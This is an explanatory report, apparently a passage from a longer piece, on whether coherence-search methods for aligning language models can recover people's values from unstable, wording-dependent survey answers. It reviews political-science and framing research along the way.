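# Can internal consistency recover human values from inconsistent opinions?

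## What is to be recovered, and the ways opinions can be inconsistent

Alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with what people intend, prefer or value. In most alignment methods, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to match their judgements. Newer methods try to do without most of those judgements. An algorithm searches for the most internally consistent set of answers, and its users treat that set as correct. The approach began with questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is sound. In 2026 researchers also tried it on political opinions and moral judgements.

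People change their answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and they hold unexpected combinations of views. Whether internal consistency can recover their values from such answers depends on the kind of inconsistency and on what "values" means.

### One respondent, two interviews

Suppose a polling firm asks a woman called Ruth the same questions in March and September. Several of the questions are close to real ones. For instance, the two about spending follow the General Social Survey, whose interviewers have asked Americans since 1973 whether the country spends "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on a list of problems (Smith, 2006).

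| Question | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government leave electric power and housing to private business? | Yes | No |
| Does the country spend too much, too little or about the right amount on assistance to the poor? | Too little | Too little |
| And on welfare? | Too much | Too much |
| Should Social Security (the public pension) expand? | No | No |
| Should people with high incomes pay much higher tax rates? | Yes | Yes |
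| Should total government spending go up? | Yes | Yes |
| Should total government revenue go down? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the deficit shrink? | Yes | Yes |

Ruth's answers on electric power and housing changed between interviews. A question's response instability is the share of people who switch like this when nothing material has changed. Switching isn't a logical contradiction, since Ruth may have changed her mind between March and September. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the survey literature, distinguishes such true change from measurement error, which is variation that comes from the question or the interview. Ruth may also have had no opinion and picked an answer to be polite (a nonattitude). Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Any one of her unchanged answers is also weak evidence of a real opinion, since someone who answers a yes-or-no question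 by tossing a coin will repeat her answer half the time.

Ruth's answers about helping the poor and about welfare clash. A report on inequality by the polling partnership AP-NORC (2020) puts these two phrases side by side. The General Social Survey's wording experiments give each version to a different random part of the sample, so the clash shows up only between groups of people. Ruth gets both versions and gives the same mismatched pair of answers twice, so her answers are stable but inconsistent with each other. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presenting the same or a very similar question in another way. Here the questions are only very similar, since "welfare" may bring particular programmes to mind, and someone who wants to help poor people but dislikes those programmes is not confused.

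The answers on Social Security and tax rates clash in a different way, because positions on these issues usually go together. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) gave nearly the same example. He wrote that someone who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes a steeply progressive income tax. Ideological constraint is the degree to which one position predicts others, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If the correlation between two yes-or-no questions is 0, knowing a person's answer to one doesn't help predict their answer to the other; if it is 1 or −1, one answer predicts the other exactly.

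Suppose 50 out of 100 people oppose expanding Social Security. Forty of those 50 also oppose steep tax rates on high incomes, but only 10 of the other 50 do. The correlation is 0.6, which is high for political opinions. Guessing people's views on taxes from their views on Social Security would be right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. Ruth is among the 20. Her combination of views is unusual but not contradictory, and which combinations are unusual changes over time. Converse's own example was the American temperance movement, which looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right by the 1960s but had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier.

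Ruth's remaining inconsistency is about the budget. The deficit is spending minus revenue, so if spending rises and revenue falls, the deficit grows, and Ruth cannot have all three things she asked for. Of her four inconsistencies, this is the only logical contradiction. The example is also Converse's, and it needs careful wording. If the interviewer had asked about tax rates instead of revenue, Ruth could have replied that lower rates bring in more revenue, which may be bad economics but is not a contradiction. Converse also noted that people feel such a conflict only if they bring the ideas together in their minds, which they may not do.

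Contradictory survey answers don't always reflect confused beliefs, because some respondents agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, studied this habit by giving some people a claim (that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump) and others its negation. Since each person saw only one version, the study could not show anyone agreeing with both. But a respondent with this habit who was given both would contradict themselves even if they had no view about the Pope.

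Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use nearly the same categories for people's ratings of AI outputs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on such ratings.) They check whether a rater is consistent over time, across wordings, across orders of presentation, and across items that involve the same value. They treat order as a separate category, but this report groups it with wording because both concern how a question is asked.

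### Three things "Ruth's values" could mean

Someone writing down Ruth's values might be looking for a stable disposition behind her answers, a lasting leaning for or against something that interviews measure with more or less error. *Nonattitudes* discusses a strong version of this idea, from the political scientists John Pierce and Douglas Rose, on which people's attitudes hardly change and only their recorded responses do. Smith accepts that attitudes and responses differ but thinks Pierce and Rose exaggerate the difference, because anyone who assumes a fixed attitude will take every variation in the answers as confirmation. To test for a stable disposition, an interviewer could ask Ruth the same question several times in different wordings, then check whether her answers cluster and whether they predict what she does. The interviewer might well find that she has no such disposition about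 electric power.

Another target is the most common answer in Ruth's group, which a good deal of language-model research aims to recover. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied the coherence search to survey questions about what Brazilians or Republicans think, and counted the answer most of the group had given as correct. The evidence for this target is a properly drawn sample of the group, and Ruth's own answers hardly matter. If six in ten members of her party think the country spends too much on welfare, then "too much" is the correct answer for the party, even though the other four in ten don't think so. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on justice and language models, raises the moral worry that a system can follow majority values faithfully and still impose serious burdens on minorities. It also argues that the phrase "human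 values" hides the disagreement.

Or one might want the judgement that Ruth would endorse after reflection. The usual philosophical model for this is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. To find out what Ruth would endorse, somebody would have to show her her answers on welfare and on assistance to the poor side by side and let her reconsider them. She might revise one, or she might explain why they are compatible, in which case the interviewer was wrong to see them as inconsistent. Old answers, however many there are, cannot settle this because reflection may change them, and a survey of her party cannot settle it either. *Justice After Identity* raises the possibility that language models could support a computational version of this process, though Ruth might not accept the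 result.

Researchers easily shift from one target to another. Mahbub and colleagues motivate their approach with reflective equilibrium but score it against majority answers. A high score would be evidence about what most members of a group told a pollster, but it would not show what any of them would conclude after thinking it over.

### The proposal, and why it appeals

The proposal being tested is to choose the set of answers that fits together best and treat departures from it as error. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) turned this proposal into the algorithm that later trials use, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for answers that predict one another and do not contradict each other, without using human answers as a guide.

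Ruth's three budget answers contradict each other. Changing any one of them would remove the contradiction, and logic does not settle which, so a search of this kind has to choose by fit with everything else. Because Ruth opposes a bigger Social Security, she resembles people who want lower spending, and the search would probably change her answer on spending. For the same reason, it would probably also change her answer on tax rates, where she broke no rule. The first change removes a contradiction, while the second only makes her answers more typical, and the final list of answers does not show this difference.

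People want this mostly because the alternative, training a model on human labels, is laborious and not very reliable. A label is the answer attached to an item, such as True or False, or "A is better than B", and training takes a great many of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which needed 3,603 hired annotators in five countries, working in two waves. According to Wen and colleagues, the chat versions of the Llama 2 models were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements.

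Human labels are also noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same chatbot reply to the word "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture and interface design among the things that affect ratings, and warns that annotators' standards can drift over time. Labels can also be wrong, since people sometimes prefer a fluent false answer to a true one. Wen and colleagues worry that as models take on harder tasks, fewer people will be able to judge the results. They had five people guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The guesses never contradicted one another but were often wrong, so consistency does not guarantee correctness.

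For moral questions the shortage is worse. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used the coherence search because good moral labels are scarce, annotators disagree, and norms differ between societies and change over time. Checking for consistency seems to avoid these problems. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, point out that researchers can often do it without any outside source of truth. They discuss the consistency of models, such as whether a model gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. They also recommend training on outside data at the same time, to prevent trivial solutions. A model that answered Yes to everything, for example, would pass the paraphrase test. For opinions, the obvious outside data are people's own answers, but the reliability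 of those answers was the original problem.

Some disagreement between opinion labels reflects differences in preference rather than error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed reply that pleases one user and strikes another as too long. Neither user is wrong, but a method that removes disagreement between labels can remove that difference along with the mistakes of tired annotators.

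### What the language model contributes

In the trials on opinions, the search uses a language model instead of interviewing Ruth. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. A base model has been trained only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Developers train a base model further to make an assistant model, which follows instructions and answers questions. Mahbub and colleagues use base models to produce the labels and the matching assistant models to answer new questions, because they think the further training may reduce the variety of views that the base model learned.

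Researchers get a label from a base model by turning a question into a claim and having the model predict the next word, True or False. One of Mahbub and colleagues' prompts contains a survey question about whether men and women differ in their approach to parenting, followed by the claim that most Republicans would answer "basically different". The prompt ends where True or False should come next. If the model gives True a probability of 0.9 and False 0.1 (figures invented here), the label is True and the model's confidence in it is 0.9. "Republicans" is the persona in this prompt, the description of a person or group whose answers the model is supposed to give. Replacing it with "Democrats" may change the probabilities.

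Researchers can also put other claims, already labeled, in the prompt as examples. The model continues the pattern without further training, so the labels in the prompt affect the label it predicts for a new claim. If the prompt records that a group opposes a larger Social Security, a model trained on a lot of American political writing should give a higher probability to the claim that the group opposes steep taxes on high incomes. A set's mutual predictability is how confidently a model can infer each label in it from all the others. This resembles the correlation among the 100 people, except that the people are whoever wrote the training text, and nobody sampled them. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that places with little presence on the internet may be poorly represented.

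A gold label is the answer that a benchmark, a standard test for models, counts as correct. For a maths problem, it is the right answer. When Wen and colleagues tested judgements of which reply was more helpful and harmless, it was the majority vote of four people. For Mahbub and colleagues' survey questions, it is the majority answer within the persona's group, so "accuracy" there means agreement with the majority. A model that faithfully reported Ruth's view on taxes would be marked wrong if most of her group disagreed with her.

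## Finding out why people change their answers

Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about why people change their answers, as Ruth did about leaving electric power and housing to private business. They disagree about whether someone like Ruth has a view at all, and anyone who wants to repair her answers by making them consistent first needs to know whether she does.

### People with no opinion

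Converse used a panel survey in which the Survey Research Center had interviewed the same national sample in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to Smith, people's answers to the same policy question two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5.

Converse did not believe that so many people had changed their minds. The national totals hardly moved, so nearly every change in one direction would have to be offset by a change in the other. Real changes of mind should also add up over time, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart.

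He proposed instead that some people have real opinions and never change them, while the rest have none and pick an answer at random each time. If 80 out of 100 people are guessing, which is the extreme case in Smith's review, about 40 of them will switch between the first interview and the second. The 60 people who repeat their answers will be the 20 with opinions and 40 who guessed the same way twice.

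If this is right, everyone who switched was guessing, so their second answers should not help predict their answers in the third interview. Of the 60 who repeated themselves, 20 should keep their answer and the other 40 should guess again. Half of those guesses should match the earlier answer, so 40 people in all should give the same answer a third time and 20 should switch (a correlation of about 0.33). On the question about power and housing, the real answers matched this kind of prediction almost perfectly. The match was close on other questions, where Converse allowed that there was also a little true change in opinion.

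Other evidence also suggests that surveys contain many nonattitudes. In 1978 the General Social Survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Smith reports that 22.4% said they did not know when the question offered that option, compared with 4.7% when it did not. Gallup found that 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, though a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced and only 3% knew roughly how big the deficit was. The Gallup finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can sincerely want a balanced budget without knowing the size of the deficit.

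Smith mainly objects that "nonattitude" is vague. It covers people who have no idea what a question refers to and people who understand it but don't care. It also seems to cover people who had never thought about the matter but formed a sincere opinion on the spot, and their answers do tell an interviewer something about them. Smith thinks attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, which is lost in a model with only two groups.

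### Blaming the questions

The question about power and housing covers two industries and does not explain what leaving them to business would involve. Ruth might have thought of council flats in March and power stations in September. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, built a model that allows for vagueness in questions and response categories, applied it to Converse's panel, and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from this vagueness.

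The simplest version of such a correction treats each answer as an attitude plus random error. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from attitudes. The correlation between answers in two interviews is the reliability multiplied by the stability of the attitudes. Two interviews aren't enough to separate reliability from stability, because an unreliable question about fixed attitudes can produce the same correlation as a reliable question about changing ones. They can be separated with a third interview, because changes in attitude accumulate from one interview to the next and random error does not. If the reliability stays constant, it equals the correlation between the first and second interviews times the correlation between the second and third, divided by the correlation between the first and third.

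If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 0.4, and the stability of the attitudes is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1. By this calculation, people's attitudes don't change at all, even though their answers look half random. The stability is this high because answers correlate as strongly over the long gap as over the short ones. The same pattern helped persuade Converse that people were guessing.

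They can't both be right about where the randomness comes from, and the correction can't settle it, because it counts everything that doesn't persist as error, whether it is a guess by someone with no opinion or a misreading by someone with a firm one. Converse defended the questions on the grounds that the same team had written reliable ones in other fields, and that political elites gave well-organised answers to these. Smith found the comparison with elites shaky, since the American evidence did not follow the elites over time and the questions they were asked often differed notably from the public's.

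In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as economic policy. Random errors partly cancel in an average, and the averages were much steadier than single answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, repeated this with 25 economic questions from an American panel of 1992 to 1996. Among the fifth of people who knew most about politics, the correlation between responses in the two years rose from 0.49 with a single question to 0.86 with all 25. Among the fifth who knew least, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52.

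Averaging helps, but it reduces random noise of every kind, as Freeder and colleagues point out, so the improvement does not show that the noise came from the questions. Even if an average over 25 economic questions places Ruth quite dependably on the left or the right, it might reveal little about her view of housing. An average can also mislead, because people who know little about politics often take a far-left position on one issue and a far-right position on another, and averaging makes them look like moderates.

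### Mixed feelings

Converse and Achen both assume that a person with a real attitude on an issue has only one. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, drop this assumption. They think that most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which they call considerations. Someone asked about defence spending might think of Pentagon waste, for example. When asked a question, people average over whichever considerations are on their minds. Chance affects which ones those are, though recently used ones are more likely to come up.

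Suppose 80% of Ruth's considerations favour leaving power and housing to business, and one comes to mind at random in each interview. She will say Yes 80% of the time. Over two interviews, she will contradict herself 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 for a Yes followed by a No, and the same for the reverse). If she averaged over several considerations, she would waver less, which would explain why people who follow politics closely tend to give steadier answers. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) thought the evidence fitted one dominant consideration better than an average.

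To study these considerations directly, they ran a two-part telephone survey of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. They asked about guaranteed jobs, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. A random half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half first said what each side of the question brought to mind, and then answered. Coders then marked which side each remark favoured.

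Over the two interviews, between 36% and 48% of the people who explained their answers afterwards showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. About 75% of those who had to think before answering did. The higher figure may be inflated, because an interviewer who asks for thoughts about each side in turn is likely to get thoughts on both sides.

One respondent, a teacher, argued emphatically in May for more government services and spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the same person wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Neither interview showed any sign of doubt. This was common. Conflict between a person's remarks in the two interviews predicted whether they would change their answer, but conflict within a single interview hardly did. An interviewer who meets Ruth only once is therefore unlikely to find out that she is torn.

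People whose remarks pointed the same way in both months gave the same answer on jobs 91% of the time. The figure was 50% for those whose remarks were evenly divided, but that group had only seven people. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because someone who says Yes in May and No in June, and then has to explain each answer, will naturally give reasons for Yes in May and for No in June. The half of the sample who gave their thoughts before answering provide a fairer test. The gap was smaller among them, at 88% versus 63%.

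Zaller and Feldman also predicted that making people think harder would steady their answers, because they would consult more considerations. It did not, and among the less informed, people who had to think first gave less stable answers. On jobs, the correlation between their two interviews was 0.45, against 0.68 for those who answered in the usual way. The comparison is flawed because only the usual version offered people with no interest in the issue a way to opt out. About 38% of the less informed gave no opinion in that version and 4% in the other, so the remaining groups were not alike. But the psychologist Tim Wilson and colleagues had found in experiments that asking people for reasons can make their reported attitudes less reliable, apparently because reasons are easier to put into words than feelings. This is a reason to doubt that a little reflection would settle Ruth's answers.

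### Knowing where the parties stand

If vague questions caused most of the instability, people who face the same question should waver about equally. Researchers had tested this by comparing people who know a lot about politics with those who know little. The differences were often small, which seemed to support Achen. In an American panel of 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's economic views in the two years rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable.

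Freeder and colleagues thought that the tests had measured the wrong kind of knowledge, and that knowing which party holds which positions should matter instead. They used surveys from the United States and Britain in which respondents had placed both themselves and the parties or candidates on the same issue scales. A person counted as knowing an issue if they put the more liberal party to the left of the other one in both interviews. The average of people's answers to four economic questions had a correlation between interviews of 0.34 among those who knew none of the issues and 0.82 among those who knew all four.

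Knowing their party's position went with more stable views mainly among people who agreed with it. On most issues, respondents who knew their party's position but disagreed with it had views that fluctuated a great deal, though abortion and the legalisation of marijuana were among the exceptions. Based on how many people both know their party's position and agree with it, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given issue.

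A good part of the instability seems to lie in the opinions themselves. A defender of Achen could reply that a question may be vague only to people who don't know how politicians use its terms. But then everyone who knows the terms should give steady answers, whether or not they agree with their party, and they don't. Freeder and colleagues leave open what causes the stability. Some people choose a party because of an issue, and others learn the party's position and repeat it. If many people do the latter, steady answers are a poor sign of personal conviction, and a method that relies on them will pick up a good deal of party doctrine.

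### The same question twice in one sitting

All these panels leave weeks or years between interviews, during which some people really do change their minds and some drop out. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, removed the gap by asking the same question twice within one survey. They mostly used conjoint questions, which ask people to choose between two invented alternatives, typically election candidates, described by lists of attributes. They separated the repeated questions with several similar ones, whose attributes were chosen at random, so that people would not recognise the repeat. The design comes from *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026). None of the 9,472 people in their surveys mentioned seeing a question twice.

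Across 53 surveys over three years, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. If everybody had flipped a coin, 50% would have. Jenke and King compare this with a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, where they put instability at 22%. That figure is the midpoint of a range from 11% to 33%, which is wide because some people missed the second interview. The 1948 study also measured something more specific, which candidate people said they supported in interviews a month apart. The comparison is compatible with anything from no change in 75 years to a fair amount.

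They then tested whether flawed questions caused the instability. They took four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study, fixed faults such as missing labels and two questions rolled into one, and randomly gave people the old or the new version. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also tested whether people change their answers because different considerations come to mind each time. They put the same lead-in question before both askings, which should have brought up the same considerations, but this made almost no difference. Changing the wording raised instability only when they asked questions like "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

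These null results are evidence against the simplest version of the measurement-error explanation, though four repaired questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. Other results in the same paper suggest that the questions matter more. When Jenke and King compared eleven ordinary survey questions, instability was close to zero for a question about gender and reached 53% for a long one about environmental regulation. The second question had a seven-point scale, which gave people many more ways to change their answer. Jenke and King treat complexity as bringing out randomness in the respondent, but a critic could equally call a question that people struggle to follow a flawed instrument.

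Jenke and King also gave these questions to 1,500 respondents simulated with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than real people did, so they can't be used to estimate how often real people change theirs.

Attention also matters, but even calm and careful people change about one answer in five. People with two seconds to answer were no more consistent than coin flips. Instability fell quickly as they took longer and levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. Instability was 21% among respondents with nothing on their minds before the survey and 13 percentage points higher among those who said they had been very preoccupied.

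Jenke and King attribute much of what remains to intrinsic randomness in how people choose. Suppose someone answers Yes with probability *p* every time, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance of a Yes followed by a No is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a No followed by a Yes is the same, so the chance of a change is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero only for someone who always gives the same answer, and it peaks at 50% for someone equally likely to give either answer.

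To show that people choose this way, the researchers ran eight experiments in which they told respondents the odds. In one, respondents learned only that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, and a one in four chance that Candidate B was. They then voted for four offices, with the same odds each time. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, 75% per vote. A person who chooses A only three quarters of the time will be right in 62.5% of votes on average (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Psychologists call choosing in proportion to the odds "probability matching", and they have found it in many experiments with people and other animals.

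In that experiment, 45% of people did not pick the same candidate throughout. Other versions made B the better candidate, changed the odds, checked that people had understood the instructions, or gave them ten votes to divide. The share who switched ranged from 45% to 66% and averaged 50.5%. If half the public chose randomly, favoring one answer three to one, and the other half always gave the same answer, instability would be about 19%, so randomness on this scale could account for most of the 23%.

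It is less certain whether it does. A respondent who votes A, A, A, B may be hedging, as an investor does by holding several shares. If she would split her votes that way every time, her behaviour isn't random, but the experiments count it as stochastic choice. Letting people divide ten votes practically invites them to express how confident they are. Odds that participants are told are also a strange stand-in for opinions, since nobody tells Ruth there is a 75% chance she favours private housing.

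Conjoint questions have a related problem. They present invented candidates who each have some attributes a respondent likes and some they dislike. People may be nearly indifferent between two such candidates but have settled views on abortion. Jenke and King partly checked this. Answers were more stable when the candidates differed more, but the effect was far too small to explain most of the instability. Their 23% is a sound estimate for hard choices between unfamiliar alternatives. The number could well be lower for a familiar policy question and higher for an obscure one.

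### Two publics with the same instability

Very different publics can have the same instability of 23%, assuming that every answer is independent of the one before and that Yes and No are equally popular. In one public, everybody has a usual answer and gives it 86.7% of the time, so the chance that a person changes their answer between two askings is 2 × 0.867 × 0.133, or 23%. In another, 54% of people never change their answer and the other 46% have no opinion and flip a coin. Half of the coin-flippers change their answer between two askings, which is also 23% of the public.

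| | Everyone has a usual answer | 46% flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| Change their answer between two askings | 23% | 23% |
| Give the same answer three times | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Give the same answer four times | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| Give each answer twice in four askings | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| Best possible prediction of a single answer | 87% | 77% |

A third asking doesn't help, for a simple reason. If someone's three yes-or-no answers are not all alike, then exactly two of the three possible pairs differ. The share of people who waver over three askings therefore has to be one and a half times the share who change over two, whatever the public is like. (If one answer were much more popular than the other, the direction of the answers would carry some extra information, and a third asking would help a little.)

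When people are asked four times, the two publics begin to look different. The share who give the same answer every time is 56.6% in one and 59.8% in the other, and detecting that gap reliably would take around 2,000 respondents. The share who say Yes twice and No twice is easier to tell apart. It is more than twice as high in the coin-flippers' public, so a couple of hundred respondents would be plenty.

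This weakens Converse's test, which used three interviews. He expected that people who switched between the first and second interviews would answer the third at random. The same pattern appears if everyone has a usual answer that they sometimes depart from. Someone who has answered once each way has given their usual answer once, and it is as likely to have come first as second, so their third answer will match their second half the time. The near-perfect fit on power and housing was therefore not much evidence that anybody was guessing. Longer panels are more informative. Freeder and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi on four-wave panels, whose findings fit Converse's explanation, or Zaller and Feldman's, better than pure measurement error.

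The last row of the table shows the limit on how accurately any method can predict individual answers. Even someone who knew every person's probabilities exactly would be right about only 87% of single answers in the first public and 77% in the second. A model that scored 95% on one round of answers would have to be fitting random variation in that round. This limit does not apply to predicting a group's majority answer, because individual wavering largely cancels out in a big sample.

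### What there is to recover

If Ruth has a settled disposition and noise hides it, more data will reveal it. When someone gives their usual answer 86.7% of the time, the most common of five answers will match it about 98% of the time. In practice people notice repeats, so researchers average over related questions, which works as long as those questions measure the same disposition.

Someone who chooses with some randomness could give the same answers as someone with a hidden disposition who sometimes makes mistakes. Jenke and King accept that an enduring disposition and a judgement formed afresh each time can be impossible to tell apart from the answers. But the two explanations call for different treatment of the less common answer. If the person has a hidden disposition, that answer is a mistake, and correcting it does no harm. But if Ruth leans three to one towards private housing because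 she has real reasons on both sides, the accurate description is that she chooses it with a probability of 0.75. Recording her view as True removes the quarter of her answers that reflected her reasons on the other side.

When an answer is a nonattitude, the person has no underlying opinion to recover. Their most common answer over repeated askings is as meaningless as the most common result of five coin flips. Repeated asking also cannot distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose considerations divide evenly, since both will say Yes about half the time. Zaller and Feldman's open questions can help, because a torn person usually has plenty to say about both sides and a person with no opinion has very little. A search for coherent labels doesn't include such questions, and would label each person's answer True or False to fit the rest of their answers.

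## Handling answers that depend on the wording

Asking Ruth the same question many times averages out random wavering but not a framing effect, which shifts answers in a consistent direction. Suppose 70% of people choose an option under one wording and 40% under another. A poll of 1,000 people would measure each figure to within about three percentage points and a poll of 100,000 to within about 0.3, but the larger poll would only measure the 30-point gap more precisely. The average of the two figures, 55%, can't be treated as the true figure either, because it would change if the pollster added a third wording or used one of the first two more often.

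What such a gap reveals about people's opinions depends on whether both wordings ask the same thing.

### The same facts described twice

In the best-known case of answers that depend on the wording, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 of them for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths: 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

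Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither answer is a mistake in itself. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In the version about lives saved, the starting point is everyone dead. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. In the version about deaths, the starting point is everyone alive. Six hundred deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain. The theory predicts the reversal but gives no way to choose between the two answers.

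As a group, these students broke the rule of invariance, which requires that two descriptions of the same choice lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, illustrate the same failure with a study of treatments for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living five years, but 10 in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. When the figures were given as survivors, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than patients.

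One reply is that the two versions of the disease problem don't quite match. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better in that version. The psychologist David Mandel reported that the effect vanished, or shrank a great deal, when the wording ruled out this reading. *Exactly*, by Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), repeated the experiment with precise wording, and the effect survived. A different change to the wording seems to work better. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect largely went away when both versions gave both numbers, the 200 saved and the 400 dead. Some of the original effect apparently came from stating only half of the outcome, which a careful pollster can avoid.

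This finding is solid by the standards of psychology. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page from a network that promotes reproducible research, describes how the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem in 2014 with 36 laboratories and more than 6,000 people, and found the effect again at roughly half its original size. FORRT also lists a replication by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), who found the effect with both real and invented diseases.

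Some framing effects are plainly mistakes, and people stop making them once they see how their choices combine. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The most popular pair of answers amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The least popular pair, which 3% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whether the person wins or loses. Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined amounts to 86 other people, all of whom chose the better pair.

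A consistency check works well there, because combining the two decisions shows which pair of answers is wrong. The disease problem is harder. Showing both versions to someone who switched would reveal that their answers conflict, but they could restore consistency by always choosing the certain option or by always gambling. Ruth's three budget answers could also be made consistent in more than one way.

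### Wordings that raise different reasons

The wording experiments on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" produce a gap nearly as large. Kenneth Rasinski looked at the General Social Survey's results for 1984 to 1986. Between 20% and 25% of people thought the country spent too little on welfare, while between 63% and 65% thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor. As with Ruth's pair of answers, people may not have broken any rule, and treating one phrase as a distorted version of the other would miss their dislike of the existing programmes.

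Other questions fall between the two kinds. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85% of people would let a hate group hold a rally when the question stressed free speech, and 45% would when it stressed public safety. Both versions describe the same rally, but each gives a different good reason to consider. When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both reasons together, their answers lined up better with their general political principles than when they heard only one.

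James Druckman has tested this sort of remedy on the disease problem and similar problems. In work published in 2001, he labelled the two programmes with the names of the Republican and Democratic parties, and the framing effect fell sharply because many participants chose their party's programme. In 2004, he showed some people a second version that described the problem the other way round, and had others discuss it in groups whose members had read different versions. Both methods often removed the effect. Using party names is less reassuring, because it makes answers steadier by replacing one outside influence with another.

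Chong and Druckman (2007) tested strong and weak arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and about a hate group's rally. A strong argument beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one made little difference. People who read two strong arguments on opposite sides held opinions close to those of people who had read neither. This is encouraging for anyone trying to find what people think when nobody is pushing them, but even the people who had read neither argument were answering a question that somebody had worded.

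Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing in *Real, but Limited*. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but hardly any on behaviour, and its effects were small in the more realistic experiments where frames competed. Bechtel and colleagues found in *Reality Bites* (2015) that, during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration, arguments and party cues mostly drove voters back to their existing party attachments, whichever side the argument supported. Wording probably matters most on subjects that people haven't yet argued about, and a long survey includes many of these.

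### Preferences formed while answering

Many psychologists think people often have constructed preferences, which they form while answering a question instead of recalling from memory. They therefore doubt the view we could take so far, that the respondent already has a preference and a bad question distorts it.

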